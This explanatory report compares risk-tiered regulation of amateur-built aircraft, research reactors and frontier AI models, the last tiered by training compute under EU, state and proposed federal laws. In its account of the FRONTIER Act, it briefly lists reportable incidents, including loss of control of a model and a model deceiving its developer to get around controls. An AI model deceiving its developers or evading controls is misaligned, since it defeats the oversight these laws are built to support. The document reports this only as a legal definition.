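General aviation has a much higher rate. The NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* defines general aviation as all civil flying except airline, commuter and on-demand operations, so it includes business jets and helicopters as well as light airplanes. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives annual rates. The newest estimate, for part of fiscal 2026, is in *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026) from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), a partnership between the FAA and industry.

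The accident rates below for amateur-built aircraft are old; they come from General Aviation News' *Homebuilt accident rate drops to new low* (2018). For fiscal 2025, EAA (2026) reports 42 fatal accidents in experimental aircraft, 29 of them in amateur-built ones, but doesn't give the flight hours needed to calculate a rate.

| Group | Period | Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
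| US passenger and cargo airlines | 2001–2017 | 0.006 | Flight Safety Foundation |
| Major scheduled airlines | 2024 | 0.0 | National Safety Council |
| General aviation | Fiscal 2017 | 0.83 | FAA |
| General aviation | Fiscal 2024, estimate | 0.68 | FAA |
| General aviation | Fiscal 2026 to August 24, estimate | 0.52 | GAJSC |
| Amateur-built aircraft | 2016 | 3.6 | General Aviation News |
| Amateur-built aircraft | 2017 | 2.63 | General Aviation News |

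In 2017, amateur-built aircraft had about three times the fatal accident rate of general aviation as a whole and more than 400 times the airlines' average. General aviation includes amateur-built aircraft, so the gap between them and the rest of general aviation was somewhat wider.

### How reliable are the hours?

Investigators can count fatal accidents, but nobody records every hour that private pilots fly, so the FAA estimates the total from an annual survey to which it invites about a third of aircraft owners. General Aviation News' *GA Survey Launches* (2026) describes the survey as the only source of information on general aviation flight hours. If the survey overstated the hours flown in amateur-built aircraft by 20 percent, their true fatal accident rate for 2017 would be about 3.2, not 2.63.

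The trend also depends on the estimated hours. Between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2024, the FAA's general aviation fatal accident rate fell by 18 percent, but the number of fatal accidents fell by only 7 percent, from 209 to 195. The published rates imply that flight hours rose from about 25 million to 29 million. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the increase in estimated hours.

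The *McSpadden Report*, from the pilots' association AOPA, puts the general aviation rate for 2022 at 0.68, while the FAA puts it at 0.90. AOPA uses calendar years and the FAA uses fiscal years, but a three-month shift is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

Misclassified aircraft are another source of error in accident rates for home-built airplanes. Kitplanes' *Homebuilt accidents comparing the rates* first calculated that home-builts had about 2.5 times the overall accident rate, counting both fatal and nonfatal accidents. It then found that almost a quarter of the "homebuilt" accidents in the 2014 data involved other kinds of aircraft. Removing them would reduce the ratio to about 1.9. AVweb describes the fatal accident rate for home-builts as only slightly higher than general aviation's, and reports that some home-built types do about as well as comparable factory-built airplanes.

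A comparison without flight hours also suggests a smaller gap. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, puts amateur-built airplanes at about 10 percent of the small piston-engine fleet. They had 29 fatal accidents in fiscal 2024, about 15 percent of the general aviation total and roughly one and a half times their share of the fleet. For the ratio per flight hour to reach three, amateur-built airplanes would have to fly about half as much as average, and only the survey can show whether they do. There is good evidence that amateur-built airplanes have the worse record, but only weak evidence of how much worse. Errors of this kind are too small to explain the difference from the airlines.

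### How much of the difference is in the airplane?

Accident rates alone can't show what certification achieves, because the groups also differ in their pilots, maintenance and operating rules. The share of fatal accidents caused by equipment failure is better evidence. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* found that this share was about twice as large for amateur-built airplanes as for type-certificated ones from 1989 to 2023. The comparison uses only accident counts, so errors in flight hours don't affect it.

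The failures also differed. In type-certificated airplanes, the engine or another part of the propulsion system failed in 67 percent of these accidents, mostly because of fatigue or corrosion. In amateur-built airplanes, the largest group, 36 percent, involved the airframe. Mistakes by the manufacturer or builder, which an approved design and a supervised factory should catch, contributed to 55 percent of those airframe failures.

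Still, equipment failure probably explains only a small part of the gap. According to the study, it causes about 8 percent of general aviation accidents. If it caused 8 percent of fatal accidents in general aviation and 16 percent in amateur-built airplanes, it would account for 0.07 and 0.42 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours at the 2017 rates. The difference, 0.35, is about a fifth of the total gap of 1.8.

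According to the magazine Flying, the NTSB's study of amateur-built aircraft found that the main causes of accidents were engine failure and loss of control in flight. The pilots often had few hours in that type of airplane, particularly when they had just built or bought it. Certification might have prevented some of the losses of control, because Part 23 regulates how an airplane handles near a stall, but it would not have given the pilots more practice.

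### Who bears the risk?

The FAA openly accepts more accidents in the lower tiers. For fiscal 2025 it set a "not-to-exceed" number of fatal accidents in experimental aircraft, and EAA reports that there were 42, one fewer than the limit. The FAA bases the limit on a rolling average of the previous three years, so several bad years would tend to raise it. For general aviation in fiscal 2026, GAJSC gives a target of 0.91 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, about 150 times the airlines' average from 2001 to 2017.

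The main argument for accepting this is that most of the people in danger chose to be there. Of the 321 people who died in US civil aviation accidents in 2024, all but five were aboard an aircraft, according to the National Safety Council. The figures cover all civil flying, so they do not isolate the danger that experimental aircraft pose to people on the ground, but they suggest that bystanders bear very little of the overall risk from aviation.

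The operating limits fit this argument fairly well. People on the ground have not agreed to the risk, so the FAA keeps test flights away from them. Ticket buyers usually can't judge an aircraft's design, so the FAA keeps experimental aircraft out of airline and charter service. Operators must tell anyone who does go aboard that the aircraft is experimental.

But not everyone aboard has made an informed choice. A builder who has spent years on an airplane knows its weaknesses better than almost anyone, and a professional test pilot understands the risks of the job. Someone who buys a finished home-built airplane has also chosen the risk, but knows less about it. Passengers know even less, and a child can't give meaningful consent. Section 91.319 requires the operator to tell passengers that the airplane is experimental, but not how the accident rate compares with an airliner's or how many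 hours the pilot has flown in it.

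## Why does a research reactor face lighter rules than a power reactor?

Congress told the NRC to regulate research reactors lightly. Section 104a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers reactors for medical therapy, and section 104c covers those for research and development. The NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024) explains that under both sections the agency must impose only the minimum regulation needed to promote the country's defense and security and protect public health and safety. Under section 104c it must also permit "widespread and diverse research and development." Section 103, which covers commercial and industrial facilities, including power stations, contains no such instruction.

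Minimum regulation still has to keep the public safe, so the instruction to impose only the minimum would change little if a research reactor could do as much damage as a power station. A small reactor, however, needs less equipment and oversight to be safe. It also has fewer people to deal with a regulator. Some low-power reactors have a single part-time employee, and the larger ones have four or five full-time staff, who usually handle licensing on top of their other work.

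### Purpose, power and experiments

A research reactor can lose the lightest regulatory treatment if too much of its work is commercial. *The Application of a Graded Approach in the Regulation of Research*, a paper by Adams of the NRC's staff, describes the test the agency used in the mid-2010s. A research reactor was commercial if more than half the annual cost of owning and running it went toward making materials, products or energy for sale, or toward selling services other than research and education. A commercial research reactor would have gone through a stricter process, though no reactor was in that class at the time. Congress loosened the limit in 2019. Under the earlier test, two identical reactors could have belonged to different tiers because one made isotopes for sale and the other trained students. A reactor's purpose is a weak measure of its danger unless reactors used for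 commercial work are also run longer or harder.

Until the 2024 rule, the NRC separated research reactors from testing facilities mainly by thermal power, the heat a reactor produces. A reactor above 10 megawatts was a testing facility. So was one above 1 megawatt if it had any of these features:

- liquid fuel, from which radioactive gases escape easily during normal operation
- a loop circulating through the core for experiments on fuel, which carries a greater risk of releasing radioactive material than smaller experiments do
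- an opening for experiments in the core with a cross-section of more than 16 square inches

Someone could drop a fuel element or a graphite block into a large opening while the reactor is running, and the chain reaction could then surge and damage the fuel. The 16-square-inch figure probably comes from the graphite blocks that research reactors use, which are 4 inches square.

The approval process has more required steps for a testing facility than for a research reactor. According to Adams, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, reviews a testing facility's application. The NRC must also hold a hearing before it permits construction and prepare a full environmental impact statement. For a noncommercial research reactor, the committee's review and the hearing are optional, and a shorter environmental assessment can be enough.

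The NRC's graded approach also applies within the research tier. When a licence comes up for renewal, the NRC fully reviews reactors of 2 megawatts or more, but limits its review of smaller ones mainly to design, operation, accidents and radiation protection. Emergency planning requirements have further thresholds at 100 watts and 100 kilowatts. The operator of a reactor above 2 megawatts must be able to staff an emergency response around the clock for a long period, while the operator of a 100-watt reactor need not. Required financial protection against accidents rises with power, from $1 million for a research reactor of up to 10 kilowatts to $2.5 million for one between 1 and 10 megawatts.

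### From megawatts to dose

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that operates the country's only licensed testing facility, urged the NRC to drop the "arbitrary" 10-megawatt threshold. The NRC largely agreed. It found no documented technical basis for either the 10-megawatt or the 1-megawatt threshold, and acknowledged that a reactor's power does not reflect the barriers that would keep radioactive material from escaping.

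The 2024 rule therefore classifies a non-power reactor as a testing facility if analysis shows that an accident could give someone outside a dose above 1 rem. The rem measures radiation dose according to the biological harm it can do. Americans receive roughly 0.6 rem a year on average, mostly from natural sources and medical scans.

The applicant calculates the dose from an assumed accident worse than any the NRC considers credible. Adams gives the example of reactors fuelled by metal-clad plates. The applicant assumes that some plates lose their cladding if the reactor's power is too low to melt the fuel, and that some melt if the reactor is more powerful, which releases more radioactive material. Power still affects the dose, but so do the fuel, the building and the distance to the nearest member of the public.

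The same rule raised the dose that the NRC accepts in a research reactor's accident analysis from 0.1 rem to 1 rem. Before 1994 the agency had generally accepted up to 0.5 rem to the whole body. It then used its limit for public exposure during normal operation, which it had cut to 0.1 rem. To support the increase, the NRC cited a 1972 decision by its appeal board that limits for normal operation were too strict for judging accidents at research reactors. It took the 1 rem figure from the Environmental Protection Agency, which recommends sheltering or evacuating people only when they could receive at least that much. The NRC uses the figure to judge a reactor's design, and it does not legally limit the dose people may receive in a real accident.

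The rule also ended fixed licence terms for medical and research reactors other than testing facilities. In 1976 the NRC decided to review renewals as thoroughly as new applications, and a backlog eventually built up. To reduce it, the NRC introduced the limited review for reactors below 2 megawatts in 2009. The agency now relies on inspections and on an updated safety analysis, which licensees must submit at least every five years. It argued that these reactors pose little radiological risk, age slowly and rarely change, with all the licensees together requesting about five licence amendments a year. It expected the rule to save licensees $5.5 million and itself $12 million over 20 years.

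License renewal used to give the public a scheduled chance to challenge a research reactor's continued operation. People can still read the updated safety analyses and petition the NRC to act, but they now have to find a reason to do so themselves. A research reactor still gets far more scrutiny than a home-built airplane. The airplane's experimental certificate also normally has no expiration date, but its owner never has to update a safety analysis.

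### The two ends compared

The table compares a noncommercial research reactor with a large power reactor. A testing facility falls between them because it has a fixed licence term and the higher accident dose criterion, but no resident inspectors.

| | Research reactor | Large power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Licence term | No expiry for most, under the 2024 rule | At most 40 years, renewable |
| Accident dose criterion | 1 rem | 25 rem |
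| Emergency planning zone | Often the reactor room | About 10 miles for direct exposure and 50 miles for contaminated food and water |
| Inspection | One week on site a year below 2 megawatts, two weeks at or above | Throughout the year |
| Resident inspectors | None | Full-time, based at the plant |
| Security | Depends on the type and amount of nuclear material; includes alarms and access controls | Armed guards, whom the NRC tests in mock attacks |
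| Operator licensing | Six-year licence for one location, after a written examination and an operating test | Much the same, with tests usually on a simulator |

Operator licensing differs least between research and power reactors. The NRC also requires licensed operators at research reactors to pass a written test every two years and an operating test every year, although the reactor's own management writes and gives these tests.

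However, the accident dose criterion is 25 times stricter for a research reactor than for a power reactor. A power reactor's owner must follow detailed rules in choosing a site and plan to protect people for miles around. Research reactors have no specific siting regulations, and many stand on campuses, some in engineering buildings. Adams presents the lower dose limit as the condition for this freedom. If the worst assumed accident would expose people outside to less than 1 rem, the NRC has little reason to require a plan to evacuate a town.

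The grading therefore mostly reduces what an owner has to build, document and pay for. It does not allow research reactors to expose their neighbors to more radiation. For small airplanes, by contrast, the FAA accepts a higher probability of a catastrophic failure in the lower classes.

### Why power tracks hazard

When uranium atoms split, they leave lighter, radioactive atoms called fission products in the fuel. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep releasing heat as they decay. This decay heat can melt fuel that has lost its cooling, and the fission products could harm people if they escaped. A reactor's power is proportional to the rate at which it splits atoms, so power largely determines how fast fission products build up and how much heat they give off after shutdown.

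A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives the decay heat *H* as

*H* = 0.0622 × *P* × [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²]

where *P* is the reactor's power before shutdown, *t* is the time since shutdown in seconds, and *T* is how long the reactor had been running, also in seconds. If a reactor has run steadily for a year, the term in brackets is about 0.16 an hour after shutdown, so the decay heat is about 1 percent of full power. That is roughly 10 kilowatts for a 1-megawatt reactor and 30 megawatts for a 3,000-megawatt one.

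Ten kilowatts of decay heat would warm a pool of 50 metric tons of water by about a sixth of a degree Celsius an hour, and more slowly as the fission products decayed. Thirty megawatts would bring the same pool from room temperature to a boil in about ten minutes and boil it dry in little more than another hour. A power station therefore needs pumps, backup electricity and emergency cooling, while many research reactors can be left to cool in their pools.

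The formula also accounts for running time, which licensed power does not reflect. If a university runs its 1-megawatt reactor for only eight hours, the decay heat an hour after shutdown is about 4 kilowatts, less than half as much as after a year of steady running.

The 2-megawatt line has a physical basis. Adams explains that at around this power, depending on the design, air alone may no longer keep the fuel cool enough if all the water drains away, so the reactor may need an emergency cooling system. But power only roughly predicts which reactors need one. Among the 30 licensed reactors eligible for licences without expiry dates, the NRC found only two that need emergency cooling: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's, which Adams lists at 5 megawatts, and the 2.3-megawatt reactor at the University of California, Davis. The University of Missouri's 10-megawatt reactor in Columbia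 does not need it.

Power is still easier to use, because it appears on the licence and requires no accident analysis. Regulators can reasonably use it to schedule inspections, since visiting a safe reactor too often wastes only a few days. The dose calculation is the better measure for deciding which reactors need hearings and full environmental reviews, provided it is sound.

### Two accidents

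A regulator judging by power or by dose to the public would have missed the danger at SL-1, a small Army reactor at a government test site in Idaho. It produced about 3 megawatts of heat and was a prototype for supplying electricity and heat to remote Arctic bases. It never had a civilian licence.

On January 3, 1961, while the reactor was shut down for maintenance, three men were reassembling the mechanism that moved its control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. One man lifted the central rod much too far by hand. Within a few milliseconds, the reactor's power reached roughly 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times its normal level. Water in the core flashed into steam and slammed upward, and all three men died.

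The surge was so brief that it released only about as much energy as the reactor produced in 45 seconds of normal running. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the building, and the site was far from any town. SL-1's low power was therefore a fair guide to the danger to the public, but a very poor guide to the danger in the room. The energy from a sudden chain reaction killed the men, and the size of such a surge depends mainly on how much one movement can change the reaction and very little on the reactor's normal power.

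NRC rules deal with this hazard partly through design. According to the NRC, every research reactor it licenses has a built-in feature that reduces power during a potential accident before it becomes unacceptable. The old rule about large openings in the core addressed the same kind of surge. But the 1-rem test covers only people outside the area the owner controls, so the deaths of three workers would not, by themselves, put a reactor in a higher tier. Workers depend on other protections, including operator training and licence conditions.

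The February 2021 accident at the NIST reactor in Gaithersburg, Maryland, fits the NRC's tiers better. The reactor is licensed for 20 megawatts and is the most powerful one the NRC places below the power-reactor tier. A fuel element overheated and partly melted as operators restarted the reactor after refueling. Workers had not latched the element securely, so it moved out of position and lost much of its cooling water. Radiation monitors triggered an automatic shutdown. Some radioactive gas escaped, but doses to the public were far below the legal limit. The NRC did not allow the reactor to restart until March 2023.

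High power made this accident possible. The core holds 30 fuel elements, and at full power each produces about 670 kilowatts on average, two-thirds as much as a 1-megawatt campus reactor. The NRC had correctly put this reactor in its highest tier for non-power reactors.

The tier's duties worked less well. The immediate fault was ordinary: workers had not secured a part, and a check failed to reveal it. Under the NRC's normal schedule, an inspector spends two weeks a year at a reactor of this size and examines more records than at a smaller one. An inspector can confirm from records that workers checked the latches, but not that the check was good enough. Watching the refueling would probably have helped more than adding paperwork.

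### New routes for small power reactors

The traditional rules suit large power stations cooled by water. Companies now want to sell microreactors, which produce far less power and often use other coolants. Microreactors would produce electricity or heat for sale, so they need commercial licences under section 103, where the Act's instruction to regulate as little as possible does not apply. By December 2026, the government had opened two new routes for them and proposed another.

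Part 53 is a set of NRC licensing rules meant to work for any reactor technology. It took effect on April 29, 2026, and applicants may use it or the older rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The NRC finished it more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 relies more on analyses of each design's risk than the older rules do, and its security requirements vary with the hazard.

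Part 57, which would cover microreactors and other reactors with similar risks, was still a proposal in late November. The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* describes permits that could cover many sites, including some in population centers. Owners could run reactors remotely or autonomously, and the NRC would use targeted inspections instead of full-time resident inspectors. A company could get an operating licence within six months to a year after the NRC accepted its application, according to E&E News' *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*.

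Developers can test a reactor without an NRC licence through the Department of Energy (DOE). The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) explains that the NRC regulates commercial reactors, while DOE and the Defense Department can authorize noncommercial ones, such as demonstrations. Under DOE's process, a private developer signs an agreement with the department, which then approves a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis and a final one. The process ends with a readiness review.

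Progress has been fast. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new reactor designs that had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by November 22. Five came through DOE's pilot programs and two through a national research center in Nevada. These were tests of reactor physics. Antares Nuclear, the first private developer to reach criticality, has already taken its test reactor apart to make room for one it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

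Since November 25, companies have been able to support commercial applications to the NRC with evidence from DOE and Defense Department projects, which the NRC describes as an additional way to demonstrate the safety functions of their designs. They must still explain how the earlier work meets NRC requirements and account for anything that has changed. Freedom Bunker reports a target of about 18 months for reviewing the first reactor of a kind, compared with almost 42 months for an earlier NuScale design.

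### Grading or relaxing?

Setting lighter requirements for reactors that can do less harm is grading by hazard, while lightening them for a reactor whose hazard has not changed is relaxing the rules. The 2024 rule did both when it began to define testing facilities by dose and also raised the accepted accident dose tenfold.

Supporters of Part 57 see it as a way to grade rules by risk. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that regulation should be proportionate to consequences, and that treating very different risks alike can distract from the safety issues that matter most. It stresses that a reactor must qualify for the easier rules. The reactor must hold no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, and the dose in an accident must stay within 1 rem. Pillsbury, a law firm, adds that applicants must show how the design controls the chain reaction, removes heat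 and retains fission products, among other things.

Part 57 uses the same dose criterion as the rules for research reactors, which supports the claim that it sets requirements according to hazard. The fuel limit is weaker evidence for that claim. Ten metric tons is roughly a tenth of the fuel in a large power reactor, and the mass of the fuel does not show how many fission products have built up in it.

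The attorneys general of New Mexico, California and other states, in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), accept that new technologies need new licensing rules but object to those proposed in Part 57. They note that many of the designs are largely untested. Part 57 would let applicants choose their own definitions, design standards and quality assurance programs, which would leave the states few fixed benchmarks for judging whether a reactor is safe enough. They argue that if the NRC doesn't yet know enough to set specific criteria for each reactor type, it should slow down and apply stricter standards until it does.

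Their argument is strongest on the dose calculation, because a reactor's tier depends on it. The NRC had six decades of operating experience with research reactors, so it could accept such calculations for them with some confidence. A new microreactor has no such record, and mistakes about how its fuel behaves could put it in the wrong tier. An applicant that also chose its own design standards would have more ways to get a favorable result.

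Microreactors would also operate differently from research reactors. Many research reactors run on a limited schedule with staff in the same room, while a microreactor might run almost continuously with nobody nearby. At the same power, it would then hold more fission products and have fewer people to notice a fault. The low consequences of an accident can justify some of this, but the safe operation of research reactors under light rules does not show that unattended reactors would be safe under them.

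The number of reactors also matters. Suppose that each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that exposed a neighbor to 1 rem. Such an accident would happen about once in 320 years among 31 reactors but about once in ten years among 1,000, even though each neighbor would face the same risk. A criterion applied to each reactor separately therefore cannot limit the total number of accidents in the country.

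Some of the NRC's other changes are more clearly relaxations. In July 2026 it proposed removing the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" while keeping its numerical dose limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Workers at a large power station could then lose a protection even though the plant had become no safer, so the case for the change has to be that the extra protection was not worth its cost.

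In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, and the NRC would no longer have to send it licence renewals. The rule is due to take effect on February 1, 2027, unless it draws significant objections. Sorting reviews by novelty is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but an old, familiar reactor can be more dangerous than a small new one.

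The rule on DOE and Defense Department evidence does not change the safety requirements. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. Thorough reviews depend on the agency's staff, and it has been losing them. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks."

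The tests have also produced little evidence so far. A reactor that has only just sustained a chain reaction has produced few fission products and little decay heat, so testing it provides almost no evidence of how the fuel holds up after months at full power or how the reactor cools itself afterwards. Radiant, another developer, plans to run its 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor for the equivalent of 60 days at full power, which would provide much more evidence on both. In late November, the company was still waiting for DOE to finish the readiness review.

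## Which AI laws and proposals set duties by training compute?

Under the European Union's AI Act and several newer American laws, a model's training compute helps determine which duties its developer has. The developer has to calculate that figure itself, whereas a reactor's power appears on its licence.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

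*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

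Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good example because Meta published both numbers in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta also reports a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It used about 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors, each averaging roughly 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, that many operations would take about 69 days.

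Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below 10²⁶, the usual American threshold. EU law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California's law for frontier models does not cover it. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Two smaller models in the same family, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, used about 7 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

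Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model, so *N* in the formula should include only the parameters that each token uses. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 40 billion.

Developers also keep training a model after the first run, for example by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Each attempt uses computation that an estimate based on the first run's text leaves out. California's law counts this later computation toward its threshold. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first run and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

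### Two thresholds in the European Union

The lower tier of the AI Act's model rules covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The Act gives no compute figure for this tier. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published guidelines that treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model belongs in it, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess would not count as general-purpose even if it exceeded that figure.

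Developers in this tier must keep technical documentation for regulators, give other companies the information they need to build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to most free, open-source models.

The higher tier is for models with systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models.

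Both sets of duties took effect in August 2025. Neither requires a developer to get the Commission's approval before training or releasing a model, although the Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

### How 10²⁶ became the American threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished parameters and how the models performed in safety tests, but they did not need permission to proceed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

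California's legislature used the same compute threshold in SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could have missed dangerous smaller ones.

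A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but dropped the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

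All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report serious dangers.

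Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency reports. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using the models inside the company, normally every three months.

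In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

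The main addition in Illinois is annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal reporting of risks and whistleblower protection.

Utah considered a similar bill, HB 286, in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a two-tier system with the same thresholds as California's, set at 10²⁶ operations and, for heavier duties, developer earnings of at least $500 million a year. Large developers would have had to publish a public safety plan. Those whose chatbots had a million monthly users and could foreseeably reach minors would also have needed a child protection plan. The White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed"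 to the bill, which later failed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The most detailed federal bill with compute tiers is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft the two had released in June. That draft also covered matters such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

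The FRONTIER Act uses training compute only to decide who is a frontier developer, and then sorts those developers by money. A company's affiliates count towards its totals, and both tests cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum |
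| Large frontier developer | The same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | The same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company has to pass both money tests to move up a tier. If a start-up rents H100 processors at $2 an hour and they run as fast as Meta's did, training a model with exactly enough computation to cross the threshold costs about $140 million. The start-up stays in the lowest tier as long as its total AI spending over three years is below $1 billion. It would also stay there after spending $3 billion if it had sold almost nothing.

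Each higher tier keeps all the duties of the tiers below it. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and any risk assessments the developer made under its framework. But only large developers have to write a framework, so a smaller developer's report might contain little beyond basic facts about the model.

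All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's parameters and loss of control of a model. They also include cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

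A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A large developer must also hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.

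Large developers must also register and pay a fee. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The registration section gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement because a model is dangerous, so registration identifies developers but, unlike a safety licence, doesn't test whether their models are safe.

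A very large developer must also hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether its framework, management and safeguards are good enough. Even if the annual audit found that the developer had followed its framework, the verifier would have to report any weakness in the framework itself and recommend corrections.

The verifier submits a report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must file a further report within seven days. The bill does not separately require the developer to follow every recommendation, but the Under Secretary's regulations would specify when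 it must take corrective action.

In these reviews, safeguards are acceptable if they are adequate to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. The standard sets no probability limit, and a verifier could accept more risk from a highly useful model than from a less useful one. In aviation, the FAA's limit on the probability of catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems does not depend on the airliner's value.

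At every tier, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could stop further training, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violating an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for most other violations.

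### Changes to the federal bill

The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas the bill covers. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. If Congress had passed that version, the federal tiers could have replaced much of the state system.

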